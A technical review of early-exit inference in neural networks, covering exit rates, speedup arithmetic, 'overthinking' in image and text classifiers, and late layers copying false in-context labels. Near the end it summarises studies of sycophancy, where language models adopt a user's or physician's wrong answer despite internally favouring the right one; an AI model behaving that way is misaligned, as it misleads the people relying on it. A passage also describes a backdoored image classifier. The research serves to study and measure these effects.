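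The evidence about training is better because it compares versions of the same model. After instruction tuning, Qwen3-4B's intermediate scores became similar to its final scores at later layers than before. In Pythia-12B, this similarity rose steadily with depth early in pretraining, but by the end it stayed low through the middle layers. Further training seems to make early exits harder, at least with an untrained readout.

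### Exit rates for different kinds of text

Kaplan used a fitted readout at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. He collected 60 prompts for each of seven kinds of text, fitted the readout on the responses to 48 of them, and measured exits on the other 12. As in his comparison of readouts, an early token counts as acceptable if it is among the full model's most likely tokens (its 90% nucleus). For each kind of text, he chose the lowest threshold on the top probability at which 90% of the exiting tokens were acceptable. He repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, again exiting halfway through the network.

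| Kind of text | Threshold, 1.5B | Exits, 1.5B | Exits, 7B | Exits, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Extracting facts | 0.62 | 66.9% | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| Customer service | 0.70 | 56.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% | 24.6% | 52.5% |
| English explanations | 0.89 | 21.8% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| The same, with fixed instructions | 0.91 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 19.6% |
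| Chinese explanations | 0.98 | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.4% |

If the kind of text weren't known in advance, a system would have to use the strictest threshold for everything. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, that would be 0.98, and exits on arithmetic would fall from 96.4% to 50.4%. Kaplan therefore advises calibrating the threshold separately for each use of a model.

The exit rates vary much more than the quality of the early predictions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 87.4% of all early tokens were acceptable for arithmetic and 45.8% for Chinese. Raising that share to 90% among the tokens that exit means holding back only a few of the worst tokens for arithmetic, but most tokens for Chinese, including many good ones. Only 7.6% of the Chinese tokens exit. Out of every hundred Chinese tokens, 45.8 are acceptable but only about 7 of those exit, because the model's confidence doesn't identify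 the rest reliably enough.

This may also explain why Wei and colleagues found that the kind of text made little difference. They averaged the similarity of Qwen3-8B's scores over all tokens on four benchmarks, whereas an exit rate depends on how many tokens clear a strict threshold. Their benchmarks also covered a narrower range of text.

The Chinese and English prompts ask about the same topics, so Kaplan attributes the difference to language. But the effect isn't consistent. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Chinese tokens exited slightly more often than English ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger share of all early tokens was acceptable in Chinese than in English (56.7% against 53.2%), although fewer Chinese tokens exited. No native speaker reviewed the Chinese prompts.

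### Readout, criterion and tolerance

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the readout. When Kaplan compared readouts at the middle layer, the unembedding alone almost never gave an acceptable token, while a fitted matrix usually did. Wei and colleagues used an untrained readout, so they were unlikely to find many usable exits that early, whatever the model had computed by then. Shen and Zou used trained exit layers on Llama 3.2 1B, another recent model, and found that oracle exits allowed a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times with a 6% drop in accuracy.

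The criteria also differ. Kaplan's nucleus criterion accepts some tokens that would change the text. Wei and colleagues' similarity threshold compares the scores of every token in the vocabulary, most of which the model would never write.

The difference in tolerance matters more for anyone using the results. Wei and colleagues limit how many final answers can become wrong. Kaplan's calibration limits only the share of exiting tokens outside the nucleus, and one in ten is a lot in a long response. If 96% of the tokens in a 200-token answer exit early, that rate would put about 19 of them outside the nucleus.

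The percentage of tokens that exit early differs from the percentage of layers skipped. A token that exits halfway skips half the layers, so exit rates of 96% and 8% at that point correspond to skipping 48% and 4% of the layers on average.

Neither study rules out larger savings by other means. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues, 2024) reports that an oracle that chose how many layers to use for each text could match the full model's performance with 23.3% of the layers on average. It also reports that skipping layers within the network harms a pretrained model's performance much less than stopping early.

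### Similar scores, late answers

The results for gpt-oss-20B show how much the criterion can matter. Wei and colleagues rate it highest because its intermediate scores are similar to the final ones at nearly every depth. Yet among the six models Hu studied, its top tokens settle latest.

Wei and colleagues explain the high similarity by saying that the model forms the overall distribution early and then makes small adjustments among tokens with similar probabilities. They found that the model's ten highest-ranked tokens kept changing from layer to layer, which fits this explanation and would also explain the late settling.

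But cosine similarity can be high even when the predictions differ. Suppose three tokens have scores of 10, 12 and 11 at an early layer and 10, 11 and 12 at the last. The cosine similarity is 0.997, although the top token has changed. Subtracting 11 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.5. So if gpt-oss-20B adds roughly the same amount to every token's score, its layers will look similar for a reason unrelated to their predictions. The few tokens that compete for first place also have little effect on the similarity, because the model's vocabulary has about 201,000 tokens.

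The oracle's thresholds suggest that high similarity isn't enough for a safe exit in gpt-oss-20B. To stay within the five-point limit, the model needed a similarity of 0.96 on MMLU and 0.93 on GSM8K, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for Llama2-7B. Even then, it skipped an average of only 1.7 and 1.1 of its 24 layers. In Hu's study, the median token settles with about three layers left. The two studies rank the model very differently, but in both, most of its layers have to run before the answer is safe.

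### Sixty arithmetic problems

Kaplan used 60 new arithmetic problems to test whether high fidelity preserves correct answers. The table shows how many problems each model solved and, in brackets, the share of tokens that exited halfway.

| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

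All three models lost many correct answers, even though arithmetic had the highest fidelity of the seven kinds of text. A stricter threshold helped the two larger models considerably but hardly helped the smallest. Kaplan didn't grade answers at the much lower thresholds that give exit rates of 96% to 98%, but those answers would presumably be no better.

Averages over tokens hide this loss because a few tokens determine whether the answer is right. Kaplan estimates that of the roughly 200 tokens in a response, perhaps five contain the answer. If those five were wrong in every response and all the others were acceptable, fidelity would be 97.5% and the model would solve none of the problems. The other tokens mostly belong to formulaic phrases, which are easy to predict at early layers and keep the average high.

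The fidelity figures also come from text the full model wrote, so they don't measure the drift that builds up when the system generates its own text. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, one model began with a plausible explanation, then wrote "Miles: 1000" and started repeating itself. In a separate measurement with Qwen2.5-7B at a threshold of 0.7, responses to arithmetic problems stayed coherent for a median of 56 tokens. Many of the wrong answers may therefore come from text that became incoherent before the model reached the calculation.

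To separate the two causes, one could take solutions written by the full model and replace only the answer tokens with early predictions. If most answers were still right, the main problem would be text drift.

Kaplan adds that the nucleus criterion is too lenient just before a digit, where many digits are plausible. That can only be true where the full model gives no single digit more than 90% of the probability, because otherwise that digit would be the only one in the nucleus. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss a little, because a response counts as correct only if the right number is among the last three it contains. A response that reaches the right answer and then gives three or more other numbers is marked wrong.

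Shen and Zou's results show a milder version of the same problem. On GSM8K, their system chose the same next token as the full Llama 3.2 1B 98.03% of the time, but accuracy fell from about 33% to 29.3%, a loss of about one in eight correct answers. Responses were around 100 tokens long, so they averaged about two mismatches each, most of which did no harm.

The two 2026 studies are much closer in their final answers than their exit rates suggest. Wei and colleagues used a five-point limit, which would allow a loss of three problems out of 60. Kaplan's best configuration, Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.85, lost 20.

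### What an exit saves after paying for the test

Kaplan measures the cost of each exit test, which is mostly the unembedding, in layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a test costs as much as 2.4 layers. With the exit after layer 14 of 28 and 52% of tokens leaving there, he estimates the speedup as

$$\frac{28 + 2.4}{14 + 2.4 + 0.48 \times 14} = \frac{30.4}{23.12} \approx 1.31 .$$

The numerator is the full model with one unembedding. In the denominator, every token runs 14 layers and the test, and the 48% that continue run 14 more layers. The calculation leaves out the second unembedding that those tokens need for their final prediction at layer 28. Including it adds about $0.48 \times 2.4$ to the denominator and reduces the speedup to 1.25.

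The omission matters more for smaller models, where the test costs more relative to a layer. Without the second unembedding, the formula can never predict a slowdown, however expensive the test is. If $x$ is the share of tokens that exit after layer $e$ of $L$ and $u$ is the cost of the test in layers, early exits save computation only when

$$x > \frac{u}{L - e + u}.$$

For an exit test halfway through the network to break even, about 15% of tokens must exit there in Qwen2.5-7B, 26% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model (where a test takes as much computation as 5 layers) and 43% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model (where it takes as much as 9.2 layers). At the calibrated exit rates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with early exiting would be about 1.68 times as fast as the full model on arithmetic, but roughly 10% slower on Chinese explanations and slightly slower on English ones.

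Kaplan also timed Qwen2.5-7B on a laptop. With 26%, 52% and 60% of tokens exiting early, it ran 1.12, 1.30 and 1.35 times as fast as the full model. His formula predicts 1.14, 1.31 and 1.38, while the version with a second unembedding predicts about 1.07, 1.25 and 1.32. The measured speedups are closer to his formula at the first two exit rates and about equally close to both at 60%. But he set the exit rates in advance instead of using the model's confidence to decide when to exit, so the program he timed may also have left out the second unembedding.

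Moving the exit earlier saves more layers per exiting token, but fewer tokens exit. At a threshold of 0.85 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Kaplan estimates speedups of 1.26, 1.21 and 1.16 for exits after layers 9, 14 and 18. Counting the second unembedding lowers these to about 1.12, 1.09 and 1.06. He recommends placing the exit as early as the required fidelity allows. Given his arithmetic results, it would be safer to base the limit on a required number of correct answers wherever someone can check them.

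## Can extra layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one?

Kaplan's early exits lost answers that the full models got right. But an intermediate layer can also give the right answer when the last layer gives a wrong one. *Shallow-Deep Networks*, a study of image classifiers by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, calls this destructive overthinking and measures how often it happens. If the last layer is also right, the overthinking only wastes computation.

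### Seven predictions for each image

The researchers attached six internal classifiers to each of four trained convolutional networks, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation. Each classifier shrinks the layer's output before applying a single fully connected layer. In their main analysis, they froze the original network and trained only the new classifiers, so the final predictions did not change.

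Their main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 10,000 small test photographs in 200 classes. The network classifies about 59% of them correctly. The rounded figures in the paper give this breakdown:

| | Some internal classifier is right | None is right |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction right | 55% (wasteful) | 4% |
| Final prediction wrong | 16% (destructive) | 25% |

An earlier exit had given the right answer for 16 of the 41 percentage points of error. Stopping every image at its first correct prediction would cut computation by 43% and raise accuracy to 75%, but this requires knowing the correct labels in advance.

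### What the destructive cases look like

Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. One shows a banana with its top exposed, and the final classifier labels it "ice cream". Heat maps suggest that the first classifier relied on the banana's overall shape and the final one on details such as the exposed top. The researchers hypothesize that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the label.

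That may be true of the banana, but luck could produce just as many cases. The other six classifiers all fail on about 2,500 images. Random guessing among 200 classes would get about 13 of these right, and guessing among 55 plausible classes would get about 46.

The clearest case of later layers turning correct answers into wrong ones comes from a VGG-16 deliberately trained with a backdoor, which makes it label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such images, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final one 12%. Exiting once the top probability reached 0.8 restored accuracy to 84%. Always exiting at the fourth classifier would also be far more accurate than using the last layer, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the right layer for each image.

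### Disagreement as a warning sign

Kaya and colleagues also use the internal classifiers to flag likely errors. Their confusion score adds up how far each internal distribution $p_i$ is from the final one:

$$D(x) = \sum_i \lVert p_{\text{final}}(x) - p_i(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Suppose the final classifier gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and two internal ones give "cat" 0.3 and 0.6. The distances are 1.0 and 0.4, which add up to a score of 1.4. The researchers then rescale the scores using their mean and standard deviation on the training images.

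For VGG-16, the rescaled confusion score averaged −0.29 on correct predictions and 0.71 on wrong ones. Only 228 of the 4,135 errors had a lower score than the average correct prediction. By contrast, the final classifier gave 980 errors higher confidence than the average correct prediction. These counts cover missed errors but not the many correct predictions that a cut-off at the average will also flag. The two measures may flag different numbers of correct predictions, so confusion's advantage could be smaller than it looks.

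A high score also doesn't indicate which prediction to trust, because the internal predictions differ from the final one whether later layers ruin a correct answer or fix a wrong one.

### Some layer will often be right by luck

Suppose the last layer of a network with six internal classifiers is right for 60 of 100 images, and at least one of the seven predictions is right for 80. This doesn't show that a good exit rule could reach 80% accuracy, because picking the correct prediction for each of those 80 images requires the label.

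Guessing alone could account for most of the extra 20. Suppose that on the 40 images the last layer gets wrong, each internal classifier picks independently among ten plausible labels. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47,$$

or about 19 of the 40 images. With only two labels, it would be $1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.98$, or 39 images. Real classifiers in one network tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these numbers, but the calculation shows how little knowledge a high best-of-all-layers score requires.

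Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *RAEE* that some intermediate layer is right for 90.66% of the film reviews that RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, gets wrong. Each review has two possible labels, so a review falls outside that 90.66% only if every layer picks the same wrong label. If one layer always answered "positive" and another always answered "negative", the figure would be 100% even though neither used the review. Huang and colleagues' exit rule raised accuracy on this task from 83.60% to 84.63%.

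VGG-16 shows a similar gap. With confidence-based exits and the best threshold, its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 58.6% to 60.4%, a small part of the 16-point gain that the best-of-all-layers count suggests. In the destructive cases, correct internal predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 elsewhere, so a confidence rule misses most of them. We would also expect such low confidence if these predictions were lucky guesses.

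The same problem arises when researchers choose one layer per dataset. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) finds that three transformers that detect outliers perform 4.7% to 7.3% better on real-world data at each dataset's best layer than at the last one. But when a model exits at the same layer for every dataset, moving the exit earlier leaves average performance close to the final layer's at first and then lowers it. The best of 10 or 12 noisy scores will usually beat the last one even if no earlier layer is actually better, though some datasets may suit earlier layers.

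One can estimate how much of such a gain is luck by choosing the best option on one set of results and scoring it on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) does this for the number of sampled answers to put to a vote on each science problem. Choosing the best number in hindsight seemed to add 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing it on half the samples and scoring it on the other half lowered this best-case accuracy by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and a further check suggested that the hindsight figures were overstated by even more. For layers, one could train the network several times, find each image's best exit in some of the runs, and test it in the others.

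### Answers broken and answers mended

A fairer way to judge the later layers is to pick one exit in advance and compare it with the last layer on the same inputs. The later layers have broken an answer if the exit was right and the last layer is wrong, and mended one if the reverse is true. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial questions, counts such changes as "harms" and "rescues" when a model revises its answers. With $b$ broken and $m$ mended answers among $n$ inputs,

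$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{last}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{exit}} = \frac{m - b}{n}.$$

The invented network below has four exits before the last layer, which is right for 60 of 100 inputs.

| Exit | Right at this exit | Broken later | Mended later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 50 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 57 | 7 | 10 |

If four of the broken inputs appear at two exits each, the 24 entries in the third column cover 20 different inputs, and at least one layer is right for 80 of the 100. Every exit is still less accurate than the last layer, because the later layers mend more answers than they break. For exit 4, even the direction of this difference is uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 7 to 10 would occur 63% of the time if each of the 17 changed answers were equally likely to be broken or mended.

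The published figures for VGG-16 allow part of this count. The first internal classifier was right for 24% of the images. The layers after it changed 3% of all answers from right to wrong and about 38% from wrong to right. The sixth classifier was right for 59.3% of the images, slightly more than the final one, so the layers after it made roughly 70 more of the 10,000 answers wrong than they corrected. In the other three networks, no internal classifier was as accurate as the final one on this dataset.

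Even the 70 wrong answers may not be due to the extra layers, because the sixth classifier and the final one have different designs and the researchers trained them separately. One could check this by training a new classifier with the sixth one's design on the last layer and repeating the count.

Early exits also return some wrong answers that later layers would have corrected. *Zero Time Waste* (Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of pictures of birds against a blue sky, for which its system sometimes exits early with the label "aeroplane".

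### Is the last layer of BERT too late?

The best-known evidence of overthinking in BERT-style models is that ALBERT's error rate rises after layer 10 on a paraphrase task. Zhou and colleagues also found that patience-based exits raised ALBERT's average test score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 80.4 to 80.9. With BERT, the same method lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.6% on an inference task and from 92.1% to 92.0% on film reviews. Zhou's team suspects that BERT's intermediate layers are less suited to exits because they had no outputs attached during pretraining. Xin and colleagues likewise found that BERT's exits improved fairly steadily with depth.

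A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhou and colleagues' paper doubted the ALBERT result too. An earlier study had found a standard deviation of 6.1% between training runs on the same paraphrase task, which is larger than the rise after layer 10. That figure may overstate the noise, because a bad run probably lowers every layer's accuracy, and the rise is a difference between layers of the same network. Still, the paper should have shown the curve for several runs. The reviewer also suggested that the method might work because it combines several layers' predictions, and asked for a comparison with an ensemble of all the exits. According to the meta-review, several reviewers were not convinced by the discussion of overthinking.

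*RAEE* reports much larger gains. It raised RoBERTa-large's average score on eight tasks from 54.05 to 63.41, and its accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences from 51.45% to 84.05%. For each input, it looks up the 12 most similar training examples and exits at the layer that most reliably gave their correct labels. However, the full model it is compared with doesn't use those labels. If one layer nearly always answers "subjective" and another "objective", choosing the layer from labelled neighbours amounts to copying the neighbours' label. A natural control is to predict the most common label among the 12 neighbours without running the network. In a test with Llama-3-8B, Huang and colleagues kept only the training examples that the full model already classified correctly, and the average score fell from 57.39 to 44.38, so much of the gain depends on labels for examples the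 model gets wrong.

### Combining several exits

If different layers make different mistakes, a system might gain by combining their predictions, without having to know which layer is right. Wołczyk and colleagues freeze the original network and pass each exit's scores on to the next exit. They then combine the exits so far with a weighted geometric mean. The combined probability of class $c$ at exit $m$ is

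$$q_m(c) \propto b_m(c) \prod_{j \le m} p_j(c)^{w_{m,j}},$$

where training sets the class factors $b_m(c)$ and the weights $w_{m,j}$. A class needs a reasonable probability at every exit to score well, so a single confident mistake is less likely to stop the computation.

On CIFAR-100, the original VGG-16 was right 70.4% of the time. Independent exits reached 71.5% at best, and the combined ones 73.6%. Because the network is frozen, the gain can't come from retraining it. Wołczyk and colleagues also estimate that perfect use of earlier answers would raise accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%, but they count every error that any earlier exit had right, so the estimate includes the lucky guesses. (They say this would avoid over 60% of the errors, but the two accuracies imply 40%.)

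In *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2021) let all the exits reached so far vote, and add a training loss that encourages their predictions to differ. On five tasks, ordinary ALBERT averaged 76.5 on test data and the patience rule averaged 77.1. Adding the new loss to the patience rule raised the average to 77.5, and then replacing patience with voting raised it to 77.7. Most of the improvement over patience therefore came from the new loss.

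*BEEM* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adds up the weighted confidence of successive exits as long as they agree, and restarts the sum when they disagree. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the last layer of ordinary ALBERT.

| Task | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Inference (RTE) | +0.7 | +0.6 |
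| Questions and passages (QNLI) | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Equivalent questions (QQP) | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The thresholds were chosen on validation data, which could explain why the gain on MNLI disappeared on test data. The average test gain is about 0.3 points, with speedups of 1.77 to 2.06 times, measured in layers.

A system with early exits is more accurate than its last layer if the exits make fewer errors than the last layer would on the same inputs, which again means counting the correct answers that exiting early breaks and the wrong ones it fixes. Bajpai and Hanawal instead claim that their system is guaranteed to be more accurate if the error rate among the inputs leaving at each exit is below the last layer's overall error rate. This doesn't follow, because the inputs that leave early are usually easier. Suppose the last layer gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, 2 among the 60 that leave early and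 8 among the other 40. If 4 of the 60 early answers are wrong, their error rate is 6.7%, below the last layer's 10%, but the system makes 12 errors instead of 10. Zhou and colleagues' proof for the patience rule also compares error rates on different sets of inputs.

### A fair control

As with the patience rule, the fair comparison for an early exit is with the last layer of the same trained network. Kaya and colleagues trained VGG-16 from scratch together with its internal classifiers, and the best of these classifiers reached 63.1% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, 4.5 points above the original network. That difference combines the effect of training the network with the classifiers and the effect of exiting early.

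Researchers should choose the exit rule and its threshold before looking at the test data, and repeat the count over several training runs. If a system combines predictions from several exits, they should also compare it with a full-depth ensemble that combines all the exits, including the last. If that ensemble is just as accurate, the gain comes from combining predictions, not from skipping the later layers.

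Comparing early exits with a separately trained shallow model addresses the more practical question of whether the exits are worth having. *CascadeBERT* (2020) found that keeping only BERT's first few layers and training them for the task gave better results than DeeBERT's exits. Small models pretrained from scratch also clearly beat those exits, especially at shallow depths.

None of these controls shows directly that the later layers caused an error. Testing that requires changing those layers and checking whether the correct answer returns, as *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) does with language models given false examples.

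## Why do late layers follow false examples in a prompt?

Language models can learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the examples have wrong labels, the model tends to repeat the mistake. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt read the predictions at every layer to see where this happens. They then removed parts of the late layers to see whether this restored the correct answers.

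### Correct and false labels, layer by layer

The researchers tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on fourteen text classification datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt held up to 40 examples. In one condition, all the labels were correct. In the other, the researchers swapped the labels by a fixed rule, so every example of a class had the same wrong label. For instance, every plant might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal", and every animal "plant".

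With 40 examples in the prompt, the 28-layer model GPT-J classified 65.5% of new inputs correctly when the examples' labels were correct and 37.4% when they were false. These figures correct for a model's general preference for certain labels. The false examples also made GPT-J more likely to follow the false rule. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that rule would give about twice as often after 40 false examples as it did without any examples.

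Accuracy measured with the logit lens is similar through the early layers whether the examples in the prompt have correct or false labels. After what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, accuracy keeps rising with correct labels but falls with false ones. They place this point at the layer where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. It came between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 for the 32-layer Llama-2-7B.

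The table gives average accuracy with false labels, in percent, when the researchers set different parts of the late layers to zero. Removing the late layers completely is the same as using the logit lens.

| Model (last layer left intact) | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late feed-forward networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (30 of 48) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
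| GPT-J (16 of 28) | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (32 of 44) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raises its accuracy by 10 points with false labels and lowers it by only 1.5 points with correct ones. False labels still lower accuracy by 16 points at layer 16, so stopping there prevents less than half of the loss. The gains are smaller for GPT2-XL (under 3 points) and GPT-NeoX (under 1 point). Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so either of these smaller gains might be due to chance.

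The results for individual datasets, which include two toy tasks, are also uneven. Stopping early beat the full model on all 16 tasks for Llama-2-7B, but on only 12 for one of the four Pythia models and 11 for each of the other three. If stopping early were equally likely to help or hurt on each task, it would still beat the full model on at least 11 about one time in ten. The exit layer differs between models, and choosing it after seeing the results would inflate these counts. The results also vary with the wording of the prompt, since accuracy on the film reviews with false labels rose and then fell across the layers for only ten of 15 formats.

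### Heads that copy earlier labels

An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights and can bring in different information from earlier tokens. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helps as much as removing the whole late layers, while removing the late feed-forward networks barely helps. Only attention can fetch a label from an earlier example, and a feed-forward network can at most strengthen that label afterwards. GPT-NeoX doesn't show this pattern, but it had little accuracy to recover.

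Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples, prefer labels that follow examples of the same class as the new input, and make those labels more probable. A prefix-matching score measures the first two properties. Let $a_i$ be the attention that a head pays to the label of example $i$, $c_i$ the true class of that example, $c$ the class of the new input and $K$ the number of labels. Then

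$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i .$$

Suppose the new input is "beet", and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels that follow earlier plants, 0.1 on those after sports and 0.1 on those after animals. Its score is $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. If all the plants are labeled "sport", this head will copy "sport". A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores 0.

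The scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layers. The researchers suggest that these heads rely on complex features of the examples that earlier layers haven't computed yet.

To test whether the heads cause the errors, the researchers zeroed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the model's heads. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads hardly helped. Removing the chosen heads helped even on other kinds of text, which is impressive because the researchers had selected them using a single toy task. But 38.9% is an average of percentages, and a slight change in a small gap is a large percentage. When half of the labels were false, for example, removing five random heads widened the gap on one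 dataset by 218%.

Applying the logit lens to each head's output confirmed the third property. The five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads showed almost no difference.

Much of the gap remains after these heads are zeroed. Other parts of the network may also copy labels, or zeroing the heads may itself do some damage. The researchers suggest replacing a head's output with its average value instead, which would be a fairer test.

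### Is it a mistake to follow the examples?

The prefix-matching score doesn't depend on whether the labels are true. The same heads would copy correct labels from correct examples, which is part of what in-context learning requires. If 40 examples all follow the same unusual rule, the user may well want the model to follow it too, but a model that did so perfectly would get every answer wrong when scored against the true labels.

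Other researchers distinguish between giving the true answer and following the examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) expects a model to give the true answer when the example labels are random, but the flipped one when the labels are consistently flipped. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the opposite problem, why small models fail to adopt flipped labels.

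Halawi and colleagues also tried random labels, which are better evidence of a mistake because they contain no consistent rule to learn. Random labels still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and a mix of correct and false labels lowered it by 12. Stopping early helped in both cases. Removing the five heads closed 31% of the gap for random labels, but only 15% for the mix.

Another experiment suggests that the early layers rely on what the label words already mean. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews, early exits no longer did better than guessing with false examples. Exiting early can therefore protect a model from bad examples when it already knows the task, but it would be of little use when only the examples define the task.

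*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies tasks of this second kind, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. Without examples, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models could only guess. The researchers made one example false and left the rest correct, so following the false one was clearly a mistake. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and by up to 58. When the false example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer used the false operation 81% of the time.

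Some late heads contributed to these errors by reducing their support for the correct operation when an example was false, but stopping before the late layers wouldn't have helped. Overall, those layers raised the probability of the correct operation more than that of the false one. About nine layers before the end, the logit lens gave the correct and false operations almost equal probabilities, 0.026 and 0.025. At the last layer, it gave them 0.39 and 0.22.

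Jiao and colleagues also found heads in the early and middle layers that attend too much to examples in certain positions. Masking these heads weakened the late heads' support for the false operation. Masking a few of the heads they identified improved performance by over 10%.

### Tests on newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, eight examples that all had the same label. When every label was "cat", the models recognized descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four of the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Predicting "cat" after eight identical labels could be a reasonable inference, but no single label dominates the mixture, so the models must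 be doing more than copying one repeated answer.

In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, even when all the examples were labelled "cat", but never did by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model finds the correct answer and then overrides it. But every input in this test described a dog, so a lens that always favoured "dog" at those layers would give the same result. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell to 49% by the final layer, which suggests that the lens readings partly reflect something other than the false examples. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would help test Liu's conclusion.

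Liu's intervention doesn't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, he replaced the attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a prompt with correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 from the correct prompt. Replacing feed-forward outputs made little difference, as in GPT-J. Layer 7 of 16 mattered most, so the influence of false labels doesn't have to begin late in the network. Zeroing the most influential heads didn't help, and it lowered accuracy with correct labels.

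A user's mistaken opinion can have a similar effect. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) told models that a physician favoured a wrong answer. Under the logit lens, that answer overtook the correct one and stayed ahead from layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studies agreement with users by copying a late layer's state between prompts with and without an opinion.

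But the opinion may start to have an effect before the layer where the wrong answer becomes readable. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the opinion enters the last token's residual stream earlier, in a form that the logit lens can't read. Later layers then use it to retrieve an answer. Halawi and colleagues' critical layers could likewise be where copied labels become readable, after earlier layers have prepared them.

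The override may also be absent in larger models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared cases where a model agreed with a mistaken user with cases where it didn't, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. If late layers overrode a correct answer, the difference between the two groups would peak midway through the layers and then shrink, but in Llama-3.1-70B it peaked at the final layer.

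### Exits as protection

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, turn early exits into a safeguard. Their system exits when the top label's probability reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the system discards the examples and uses the answer that the full model gives without them. It measures harm against that same answer:

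$$\ell_c = \text{loss (exit, with context)} - \text{loss (full model, without context)}.$$

When answers are scored as right or wrong, $\ell_c$ is 1 if the context makes a correct answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer correct, and 0 otherwise. Like CALM, the system chooses its threshold on calibration prompts, and it guarantees with high probability that the average of $\ell_c$ stays below a chosen tolerance.

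CALM's procedure would count each −1 as 0, because it needs losses between 0 and 1. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to $(\ell_c + 1)/2$, so that helpful examples can offset harmful ones. This allows earlier exits but weakens the guarantee for anyone with bad examples. Suppose half of the prompts contain helpful examples and half harmful ones, and the model is right 60% of the time without examples. If the system is right for 85% of the helpful prompts and 40% of the harmful ones, its average is 62.5%. The system then meets even a tolerance of zero, although accuracy on the harmful prompts fell by 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover each group separately. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts contain the same mixture as the calibration prompts.

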